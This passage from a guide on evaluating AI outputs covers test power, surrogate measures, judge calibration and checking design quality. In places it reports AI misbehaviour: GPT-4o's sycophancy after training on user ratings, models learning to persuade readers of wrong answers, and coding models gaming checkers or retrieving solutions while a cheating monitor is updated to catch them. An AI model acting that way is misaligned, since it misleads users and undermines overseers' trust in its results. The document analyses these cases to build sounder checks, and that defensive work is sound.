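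A charity with 10,000 addresses might run the test anyway, with 5,000 people in each group. If the true rise is 0.2 percentage points, the test has only about a 10% chance of finding a significant improvement. The measured rise would have to be at least 0.56 points to count as significant, nearly three times the true rise. This is the winner's curse again. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) examines a published A/B test, covering only 919 visits, which found that rounding the corners of a button increased clicks by 55%. High-powered tests by Kohavi and colleagues suggest that the effect is minimal or absent.

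Outcome tests are therefore a poor way to score individual drafts. Testing 100 drafts separately against the old letter, with 80,600 recipients for each, would require sending more than eight million letters.

### Why a measured outcome is still a proxy

Even a large, properly randomised test measures only what someone chose to count. In one of the Microsoft experiments, a bug gave Bing users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked more useful beside bad results. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, which were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. A team that judged experiments by those goals would have had a reason to make the search engine worse.

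Kohavi and colleagues found a better measure by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of queries a search engine receives depends on the number of users, the sessions per user and the queries per session. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a user who stops after one query may have found the answer or given up. "Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained" recommends trying to raise sessions per user, since satisfied users come back more often. A shop comparing page designs could similarly count return visits instead of pages viewed. Better measures can still be hard to use. For several of Bing's key measures, running an experiment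 longer did not reduce the uncertainty about the effect.

Outcomes can also be miscounted. In another experiment, extra code slowed Bing slightly whenever someone clicked on a result, yet recorded clicks went up. The delay gave browsers more time to report each click, so fewer reports were lost.

OpenAI relied too much on its users' immediate reactions in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened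 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. The automatic evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Here, a few testers' vague unease was better evidence than an experiment with real users, because a rating shows only how someone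 felt about an answer at the time, and bad advice may feel good for weeks.

### Early measures that stand in for late ones

Waiting for the long-term outcome would avoid some of these mistakes, but often nobody can wait. Medical researchers have the same problem and use surrogate outcomes, early measures that stand in for late ones, such as the size of a tumour for survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard: a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. Researchers usually turn this into four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists:

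- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had tells us nothing more about the true outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. In symbols, it is P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate). Suppose a company uses first-month sign-ups to predict how many subscribers a page design will have won after a year. People who signed up must then be equally likely to stay, whichever design they saw. A design that hides a second-month price increase breaks the condition, because many of its extra subscribers will leave when they notice the increase.

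Checking these conditions requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment may fail them for another. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might predict heart disease well enough to compare two blood-pressure drugs but probably not two drugs that lower cholesterol.

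The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were much more likely to die, so doctors expected suppressing them to save lives. Three drugs did suppress them, and US regulators approved the drugs for patients with severe or life-threatening symptoms. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took these drugs, although no trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

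The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then randomly assigned heart-attack survivors to one of three drugs or a placebo. Journal Watch reported that after ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) taking either of two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) taking a placebo. Later results showed a higher risk of death with the third drug as well. The trial had enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so patients taking the drugs died more often even though the surrogate had improved.

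Fleming and DeMets explain several ways this can happen. The surrogate may be a symptom that plays no part in causing the outcome, or the treatment may affect only one of several causes. They think the most important possibility is that the treatment may also do harm in a way unrelated to the disease. In 50 trials of older cholesterol-lowering methods, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, which slightly more than cancelled the benefit. A later trial of simvastatin reduced cholesterol by 25% and all deaths by 30%, so the same surrogate was a correct guide for a different drug. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a large trial, then measuring the real outcome in that trial. A company could likewise use first-month sign-ups to reduce twenty designs to two, then follow those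 two for a year.

### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, but several together may come close. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them using two datasets. One comes from an experiment that has recorded only the early measures. The other contains older records of both the early measures and the late outcome, and doesn't need to include the treatment. The researchers use the older records to learn how the early measures predict the late outcome, then predict that outcome for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-term effect.

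In the simplest version, each early measure has a fixed weight. Suppose an online shop's records show that each extra order in a customer's first month goes with $30 more spending over the next year, and each extra visit with $4 more. If a new page design raises average first-month orders by 0.05 and visits by 0.5, the estimated effect on annual spending is 0.05 × $30 + 0.5 × $4, or $3.50 per customer.

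The estimate depends on three assumptions. First, the treatment and comparison groups must be alike apart from the treatment, once the researchers have adjusted for known differences. Random assignment normally ensures this. Second, the early measures must capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome, as in Prentice's last condition. Third, the early measures must predict that outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older records. Researchers cannot test these assumptions with the data they use to produce the estimate.

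Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertisements. Suppose the older records come from informative advertisements, where people who click are more likely to buy. An index based on those clicks would predict too many sales from clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the site to the index reduces the error. A model trained against a surrogate index could likewise learn to produce outputs that raise the index without improving the real outcome, and the older records would contain no examples of the results of such outputs.

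They tested the method on a randomised job-training programme in Riverside, California, with nine years of employment records. They set aside the later Riverside results and learned the weights from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares two ways of estimating that figure from the early data.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
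|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. Someone who assumed that the first six quarters were typical would have overestimated it by more than five points, while the index was close to the truth. However, the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year result. One of the assumptions also failed a direct check, because people in Riverside had later employment about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that a new programme could use one with a good record.

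Technology companies often use a simpler version, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an autosurrogate. They estimate the long-term effect on a measure from the short-term effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied models that predict an outcome from its own earlier values to 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months about 95% of the time. But the models found only 65% of the changes that qualified for launch on two months of data, and 79% of the changes they selected qualified. If all these figures describe the same decisions, only about a tenth of the changes qualified, and never launching anything would have matched about 90% of the two-month decisions. Two months is also a short time for measuring whether subscribers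 stay.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train a model on the reactions of real users. The Qwen Team collected records of senior software engineers at its company working with a coding assistant. The engineers rarely gave explicit ratings, but their replies often showed what they thought of the assistant's last response. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection. If an engineer rephrases a request, the assistant probably misunderstood it, and an engineer who accepts the result and asks for something new is probably satisfied.

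A language model read the engineers' replies and labelled each response positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the engineer's words as evidence, choose neutral when in doubt and record separately whether the engineer's judgement was fair. The 125,528 conversations yielded 535,737 labels. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Positive labels were rare because satisfied engineers mostly went on to the next task without comment.

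The team compared three ways of using the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning ignored them and taught the model to imitate every response. A second method gave positive responses slightly more weight and negative ones slightly less. The third, Span-KTO, made positive responses more likely and negative ones less likely, relative to the model before training, while still imitating the neutral ones. Ignoring the negative responses lowered the average score on three public benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, perhaps because even a response that an engineer rejects can contain a lot of competent work.

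The model trained with Span-KTO solved 28.1% of the tasks on Aone-bench, the company's private software-engineering benchmark, compared with 14.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller, such as 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on a multilingual version.

Outsiders cannot inspect Aone-bench, so they cannot check its tests or how closely its tasks resemble the training conversations. The benchmark comes from the same company the engineers work for, so some of the larger gain may come from learning that company's habits. The public results are better evidence that the method works elsewhere. None of the benchmarks shows whether engineers got more done or liked the new model better. To find out, the team would have to randomly assign engineers to the old or new model and measure their work.

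An engineer's reply is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the engineer has to use the code. But the reply can't reflect a fault that appears six months later. The team trained on stored conversations, so the model couldn't adapt to these engineers during training. However, the team wants to use each new model's conversations to help train the next. Over several rounds, a model could learn to write code that engineers accept quickly, whether or not it works, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to convince readers of wrong answers.

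### Harm, consent and failures that nobody can afford

An outcome test exposes its participants to any harm the new version does. CAST's organisers stopped giving patients two of the drugs when 33 of those taking them had died suddenly, against 9 in the placebo group. Some patients died because of the trial. But skipping a test does not prevent harm if people are going to use the untested product anyway. Without CAST, doctors would have gone on prescribing the drugs to many more people, and nobody would have counted the deaths.

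A team can limit the harm by starting with few people and deciding in advance what result will end the test early. The rule for stopping because of harm should be separate from the rule for declaring success. A team that checks the results every day and stops as soon as the new version is significantly ahead will often declare success by chance, but if the test is hurting people, the team should stop it before the planned end date.

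Few recipients would object to getting one of two honest charity letters. Consent matters more when a test could affect someone's health, money or state of mind, and a company may not realise that its test could do so. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It planned to let interested users opt in to an "alpha" phase before some releases. Volunteers know they are trying something unfinished, but they may be more enthusiastic or expert than other users. Randomly assigning them to the old or new version makes the comparison fair, though the result may still not apply to everyone else. They can agree to take part without knowing which version they will get, which keeps their expectations from influencing the result.

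Some failures are too rare for a test of reasonable size to find. If a system has no serious failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that a model gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 10,000 conversations would therefore take about 30,000 conversations with no cases of it, and someone qualified would have to check them all.

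Other failures are too damaging to observe even once, such as a bridge collapse or a market-entry plan that bankrupts the company. Instead of carrying out a plan that could bankrupt it, a company can open one shop, simulate a fall in the currency or study similar companies that failed. Each of these methods leaves something out. For example, a single shop may succeed because competitors haven't noticed it yet. Even the full plan would give only one result, which luck could easily decide.

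## Calibrating cheap checks against expensive ones

Suppose a consulting firm uses a model to write 4,000 market-entry memos a year. Its reviewers can't read them all, and no client will wait three years for sales figures before getting a memo. The firm can still use all five kinds of verifier if it relies on cheap checks for most memos and uses expensive ones to measure how often the cheap checks are wrong.

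### Passing work up the ladder

Exact checks run first because they cost almost nothing. Say they reject 1,000 of 4,000 memos for missing sources or budgets that don't add up. A model judge then ranks the remaining 3,000 and accepts the top 1,200. Reviewers read a small sample of the memos, including some that the cheaper checks rejected. Once a year, the firm finds out how clients who followed its advice have done.

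Every stage that rejects memos also loses some good ones. If the exact checks wrongly reject 5% of good memos and the judge wrongly rejects 7% of those that remain, the firm loses about 12% of its good memos. It can recover some of them by having a better check review the kind of verdict the cheap check most often gets wrong. Rules that use a reference answer usually err by rejecting correct answers, so TinyV, a system in Gupta and Joshi's survey, consults a small model only when a rule rejects an answer. This raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, though nobody reported how often the small model accepted wrong answers. A model judge's acceptances usually need more review than its rejections.

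### What reviewers should read

The highest-scoring memos deserve extra review because they are the most likely to be overscored and the firm will rely on them most. Memos on which two judges disagree are also a good place to look for mistakes.

However, reviewing only suspicious memos gives a misleading picture of the judge's accuracy. Suppose 36% of the 3,000 memos are good, and the judge has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10% and a false-negative rate (FNR) of 7%. It then makes about 268 mistakes. Suppose half of them fall among 300 memos on which a second judge disagrees. Reviewing 100 of these disagreements would uncover about 45 mistakes, compared with about nine in 100 memos picked at random. But both judges make the other 134 mistakes, so a firm that reviews only disagreements will find none of them. It also can't estimate the judge's overall error rates from the disagreements, because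 the judge is wrong more often on those memos than on the rest. The firm therefore has to review some memos picked at random, even though this finds fewer mistakes per hour.

A firm can combine both aims by giving every memo some chance of review and suspicious memos a higher one. It then weights the results, so that a memo with a one-in-ten chance of review counts as ten memos. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, score each item as

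G + (H − G) · ξ/π

where G is the cheap score, H the trusted score, π the item's chance of trusted review, and ξ is 1 if the review takes place and 0 otherwise. The average over all items is an unbiased estimate of the average trusted score, provided that π is never zero.

They prove that the best π is proportional to the square root of the cheap score's expected squared error, with the most doubtful items always reviewed. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance of a mistake. A memo with a 45% chance of a wrong verdict should therefore be reviewed three times as often as one with a 5% chance, not nine times. The firm has to estimate these chances, and bad estimates can make the measurement unreliable, because an unexpected mistake in a memo that had a 1% chance of review counts a hundred times. A firm without good estimates is better off using a plain random sample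 for measurement and a separate targeted review to catch mistakes.

### Correcting a pass rate

The judge accepted 40% of the memos, but some of those are bad and some of the rejected ones are good. If θ is the true share of good memos, the share that the judge accepts is

observed = θ(1 − FNR) + (1 − θ)FPR = FPR + θJ

where J is Youden's index, 1 − FPR − FNR. Rearranging gives

θ = (observed − FPR) / J

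With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 7%, θ is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.83, or about 36%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The estimator corrects only the overall rate, so we can't use it to identify the bad memos, about 192, among the 1,200 accepted.

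The corrected share is also less certain than it looks. If the FPR of 10% was estimated from only 50 bad memos, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 40% down to 26%. Dividing by J also magnifies other errors, so misjudging the observed share by one percentage point changes the corrected share by 1.2 points when J is 0.83 and by five points when J is 0.2. If the observed share is lower than the FPR, the corrected share comes out negative, which is a clear sign that at least one input is wrong for these memos.

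### Combining many cheap scores with a few trusted ones

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the basic problem: the 2026 paper notes that a small human-labelled sample gives a noisy estimate on its own, while a large set of judge scores gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. In a version called PPI++, the estimate is

(average trusted score in the sample) + λ · (average cheap score for all memos − average cheap score in the sample)

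Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 3,000 memos, chosen at random, and accept 33. The judge accepted 38 of the same 100 and 40% of all the memos, so the sample seems slightly worse than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate for the full set is 33% + (40% − 38%) = 35%. The same method works with scores out of ten.

With the error rates above, 100 reviews alone would give a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Adding the judge's scores reduces it to about 3.1, which would otherwise take about 240 reviews. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the reviews alone. This makes PPI++ safer with a poor judge than the pass-rate correction, which becomes highly unstable.

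*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the basic method assume that earlier verdicts did not influence which items people labelled. A firm breaks that assumption if it adds its reviews of disagreements to the random sample without weighting them.

### When the generator changes

Both corrections can fail when a team reuses old reviews for a new generator. Even if the requests are the same, the new model may write longer or more flattering memos, which the judge overrates. Fiedler tested this with two language models' answers to exam questions in biology and mathematics. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy between the models, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

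| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Pass-rate correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Pass-rate correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate reviews | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both made the better model look far worse, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points, so the wrong ranking looked certain. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ picked the right model but estimated its lead at three times the true size. In mathematics, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, yet sharing the error rates still produced a false winner. Fiedler also shows that reusing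 PPI++'s trusted sample for another model turns PPI++ into the pass-rate correction, with the same division by J.

The remedy is to review some of each new generator's work. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small trusted sample to learn to predict trusted scores from judge scores. For each new generator, they then check whether the average difference between the trusted and predicted scores is zero. If it isn't, they collect new trusted labels or decline to report an absolute score.

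They tested this on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 as the trusted judge. The original calibration worked for three other systems but failed for one that they had designed to be unhelpful, and the audit caught the failure. With trusted labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time and cost one-fourteenth as much as using GPT-5 throughout. Given that GPT-5 cost 16 times as much per verdict as the cheap judge, this 14-fold saving seems to count trusted labels for only one of the five systems. Labelling 5% of the prompts for each system would reduce the saving to about ninefold.

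An average can also hide errors that cancel out, such as overrating bad memos and underrating good ones. These errors don't distort an overall pass rate, but they can mislead a firm that wants to pick the best memos. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the audit within separate bands of scores when the decision requires it.

### A budget with illustrative prices

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a formula for how much trusted review to buy. If every item has the same chance of review, the best share is

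√[(c_g/c_h) · E/(V − E)]

where c_g and c_h are the prices of a cheap and a trusted verdict, E is the average squared difference between the two scores, and V is the variance of the trusted score. Suppose a judge's verdict costs five cents and a half-hour human review costs $50. In the firm's example, the judge and reviewers disagree on about 9% of memos, so E is 0.09, and V is 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.23. The best share is about 2.5%, or 75 of the 3,000 memos.

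This random sample is for measurement. The firm also needs reviews that catch bad memos and test the other stages.

| Check | Memos | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks | 4,000 | $0.001 | $4 |
| Model judge | 3,000 | $0.05 | $150 |
| Second judge, to find disagreements | 3,000 | $0.05 | $150 |
| Human review of a random sample | 75 | $50 | $3,750 |
| Human review of the highest scorers | 30 | $50 | $1,500 |
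| Human review of disagreements | 20 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Human review of random exact-check rejections | 15 | $50 | $750 |
| Follow-up of clients' results | 30 | $500 | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$22,304** |

Reviewing all 4,000 memos would cost $200,000. The 75 random reviews, combined with the judge's scores, estimate the share of good memos to within about seven percentage points. Without the judge, people would have to review about 186 memos, at a cost of $9,300, to get the same precision. According to the formula, human reviews alone would be the better choice for this estimate if the judge disagreed with reviewers on more than about 23% of memos, however cheap the judge was.

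Other parts of the budget give less certain results. Even if reviewers would have accepted none of the 15 memos that the exact checks rejected, up to about a fifth of such rejections could still be mistakes. The follow-up compares clients' first-year sales with the memos' forecasts, which tests the reviewers as well as the judge. If memos that reviewers rated highly forecast sales no better than the others, the reviewers may be rewarding the wrong things. But with 30 clients, a correlation between ratings and forecast accuracy must be at least about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance. The follow-up also can't show how the rejected memos' advice would have turned out.

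### How much trusted checking training needs

When a model trains against an imperfect checker, occasional verdicts from a trusted one may be enough to keep it learning the task. Egashira and colleagues tested this in arithmetic experiments by alternating between a faulty checker and a perfect one. For errors that had made learning stop early, using the perfect checker once every 10 steps was mostly enough for learning to be delayed rather than stopped. For an error that had destroyed the model's ability to do the task, using the perfect checker every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect checker every two steps.

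In most cases, the model still learned to produce whatever the faulty checker rewarded, but it also produced correct working. Once the faulty checker accepted everything, its scores no longer separated good attempts from bad ones, so the model learned only from the trusted steps. The faulty checker's score is therefore almost useless as a measure of progress, even in a run that the trusted checks have rescued.

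Each run had 500 steps with 256 attempts per step, so checking even one step in ten took 12,800 trusted verdicts. At $50 per verdict, human reviewers would cost $640,000, or $3.2 million if they checked every second step. A run of this kind would therefore usually need a stronger model or a slow program as its trusted check. The results also come from small models and a simple task, so memos may need a quite different checking frequency.

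Choosing which problems to check can reduce the number of trusted labels needed. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) started with a method that needs no answer key. The model attempts each mathematics problem several times, and training rewards the attempts that match its most common answer. This works at first, but when the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the error, and training eventually collapses. The researchers then obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

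| Correct answers available in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| For 20% of problems, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| For 20% of problems, chosen by the new method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| For every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels were no better overall than none, and training still collapsed. The new method uses two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer to a problem is right, and training keeps the answers it rates most likely to be right. For the other problems, the second classifier estimates how much a correct label would change the rewards. The researchers get labels for the problems where the change would be largest and leave the rest out of training.

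Part of the success comes from ignoring those problems. The rival methods also did better when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the problems with bought labels, without the unreliable majority answers. A team that can afford few labels may therefore gain as much from discarding doubtful verdicts as from choosing well which ones to check. But this is a single study of problems with definite answers, and a set of memos rarely has a majority answer to start from.

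Targeting labels here is compatible with a random audit, because the targeted labels correct the mistakes that would do the most damage in training, while the random sample measures how many mistakes there are.

### Teaching a cheap judge from an expert's comments

A reviewer who spends half an hour on a memo can explain what is wrong with it, which is much more informative than a pass or fail. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used this kind of feedback to improve a weak judge. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with a copy of the same model as the judge. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert and wrote a critique and a score out of 100 for each story it read.

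To write a rubric, the stronger model compared its own critiques of ten stories with the weak judge's assessments. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics this way and kept the three that made the weak judge agree most closely with the expert on other stories. They trained the writer for 50 steps, then had the expert score about 100 new stories. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, they stopped training and generated new rubrics from fresh critiques.

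Training directly on the expert's scores raised the writer's score by 39 points but needed an expert verdict on every attempt. The rubrics achieved up to 35% of that gain with about 3,000 expert verdicts, one-fiftieth as many, compared with 8% for the weak judge with a plain prompt. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first round of rubrics.

On a second task, writing plans for AI safety experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved about 35% of the possible gain with 30 times fewer expert verdicts. But a plain prompt achieved 39%, so the rubrics added nothing. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable judge may benefit less from explicit guidance.

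Fine-tuning the weak judge to reproduce the expert's critiques worked much better. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert verdicts, and the full gain with three times fewer. For research plans, it achieved the full gain with 10 times fewer. When Ye and Benton trained the judge on the scores alone, the writer began to game it within 200 steps. A judge trained only on the written comments was as good as one trained on both. The firm's reviewers might therefore do better to explain a memo's faults than to decide its exact score.

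The rubric experiment used 3,000 verdicts, mostly to choose between rubrics and check for gaming rather than to write the rubrics. At $50 each, the 3,000 verdicts would cost a firm $150,000. Choosing the stories where the judge and expert disagreed most produced no better rubrics than choosing stories at random, so targeting does not always help. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and their expert was a model. Human experts disagree with each other and with themselves more than a model does, so the savings could be smaller.

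### Loosening, retiring and rebuilding checks

*The verifiability gradient*, an online note about working with language models, recommends tightening a check while it still works and loosening it when it rejects valid work or keeps passing work that is getting worse. The reviewers' random samples provide the evidence for both decisions.

A check needs loosening when reviewers would have accepted many of the memos it rejected. A low average rate of wrong rejections can hide a high rate on difficult cases. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A memo about an unusual market may fail a check that works well on routine ones, so reviewers should look separately at rejections of difficult cases. The firm can often loosen a check without removing it, for instance by accepting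 "What could go wrong" as a heading for the risks.

If every memo passes a check, the check no longer helps rank them, and the firm can remove it from the score. It may still be worth keeping as a condition for acceptance, because a later model could reintroduce the fault. The firm should retire a check completely if the requirement no longer matters or if memos that pass it no longer get better verdicts from reviewers than memos that fail.

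When a generator learns to exploit a check, the firm has to repair or replace it. Repairs often take little work if a few parts cause most of the errors. In one study in the survey, fixing the 18 worst sets of program tests removed about half of the expected reward for wrong code. Other researchers retrained judges to reject particular words that had made them accept wrong answers. This prevented all eight collapses in their experiments, but a new search still found words that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

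The Qwen Team concludes from problems like these that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, so the verifier has to develop along with the generator. After each period of training, the team sampled coding attempts, especially those that had passed the tests or triggered the cheating monitor. An AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts in them, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor before training resumed. Blocking known shortcuts in advance had not been enough. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved material containing the solution, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts, so training would tend to reinforce this kind of retrieval.

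The team reports a large fall in hacked solutions. This is good evidence for monitoring, but weaker evidence that the monitor has to keep changing, because the team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, not with a fixed one. The team also counted a solution as hacked only if the monitor detected it, so a solution with a shortcut that the monitor missed would be counted as legitimate. Independent reviewers would have to read some of the solutions the monitor didn't flag to find out how often that happened.

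Constant changes also have a drawback, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable. The firm can keep a fixed set of old memos with trusted verdicts and run each new version of a check on them. This shows whether the check has become stricter, but not whether it works on the latest generator's memos, which need their own audit. With the error rates in the firm's example, 75 reviews would usually be enough to detect a shift of ten percentage points in the judge's average error, but the firm would miss a shift of five points about two times in three. Reviewing a full batch of 75 whenever the generator changes is therefore better than spreading those reviews evenly over the year.

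If the firm uses its reviewers' verdicts as training rewards, the model can learn to exploit those too. The firm should therefore never train on some reviewers' verdicts, so that it still has an independent standard for measuring everything else.

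## Worked example: checking design quality

Suppose a furniture shop has a model generate hundreds of versions of its checkout page, where customers enter an address, choose a delivery option, see the total and pay. The shop wants to reject faulty versions with little effort and then find the best of those that remain.

### Contrast, overlap, alignment and links

Text is hard to read when it is nearly as bright as its background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, measure the difference with a contrast ratio:

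(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The ratio therefore runs from 1:1 to 21:1, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5:1.

Every screen colour has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. In the grey with the code #767676, all three are 118. To get the luminance of a grey this bright, a program corrects for the way screens encode brightness:

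L = ((118/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.1812

For other colours, the program converts each value separately and takes a weighted average. Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. On a white background, #767676 has a ratio of 1.05/0.2312, or 4.54:1, and passes. #777777, in which all three values are 119, has a luminance of 0.1845 and a ratio of 4.48:1, so it narrowly fails.

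No customer could see the difference between these greys. The threshold makes the verdict repeatable, but readability doesn't change suddenly at 4.5:1. A generator optimized to pass the check could use #767676 for everything, and it would pass even if the text were also too small.

To find overlaps, a program gets each element's rectangle from the browser. Two rectangles overlap if each starts before the other ends, both horizontally and vertically. Some overlaps are deliberate, such as the item count on a basket icon, so the program needs a list of exceptions. To check alignment, it compares the left edges of the form fields. A difference of three pixels is probably a mistake, and one of forty is probably an indent. To check links, it follows each one and compares page titles, as with citations in a memo.

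These simple checks target common faults. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), eleven models completed 84 tasks in Figma, a professional design program. Model judges found misalignment or uneven spacing in 65% of the designs, overlapping elements in 55%, and content that overflowed or was cut off in 54%. The designs averaged about nine screens each, so the rates for a single screen are probably lower. Rectangles are less useful for finding the two most common faults, which were excessive empty space (70%) and inconsistencies in data or logic (68%), such as a progress bar that doesn't match its number.

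A company's brand rules can supply more exact checks. AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026), an account of a talk by company founder Thais Castello Branco, recommends breaking a brand into components such as colours, typography and spacing, then grading a new page against those components instead of an existing page. A new page can then follow the brand without copying an old layout.

A checkout page with legible text, aligned fields and working links can pass all of these checks and still be useless because nothing happens when the customer presses "Pay".

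### Testing behaviour and learning a layout check

A script can catch that fault by buying a chair with a test card. It fills in the form, chooses a delivery option, pays and confirms that the shop's system has recorded one order for the right amount. Other scripts can use a card that the bank declines, press "Pay" twice to check whether the shop charges the customer twice, or complete the purchase using only the keyboard.

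Layout is harder to specify. A designer may want the total "close to" the payment button and the delivery options "clearly grouped", but one program is unlikely to capture either phrase correctly. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, published a method in June that combines many imperfect programs. They tested it on furnished 3D rooms and on posters. For each task, it works as follows:

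1. A generator produces about 100 layouts.
2. A person labels about ten of them good or bad and can add notes, such as "the piano is not in the corner".
3. GPT-5.4 writes 50 checking programs, using a small programming language with commands for measuring distance, direction, size and overlap. It plans each program in words before writing it, which makes the programs more varied.
4. Each program votes to accept or reject every layout, or abstains. A method called Weaver estimates how accurate each program is and combines the votes.

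Weaver can estimate the programs' accuracy from unlabelled layouts. In the simplest case, half of the layouts are good, each program is as accurate on good layouts as on bad ones, and the programs make mistakes independently. Let s be twice a program's accuracy minus 1, so that s is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two programs then agree on a fraction (1 + s₁s₂)/2 of the layouts.

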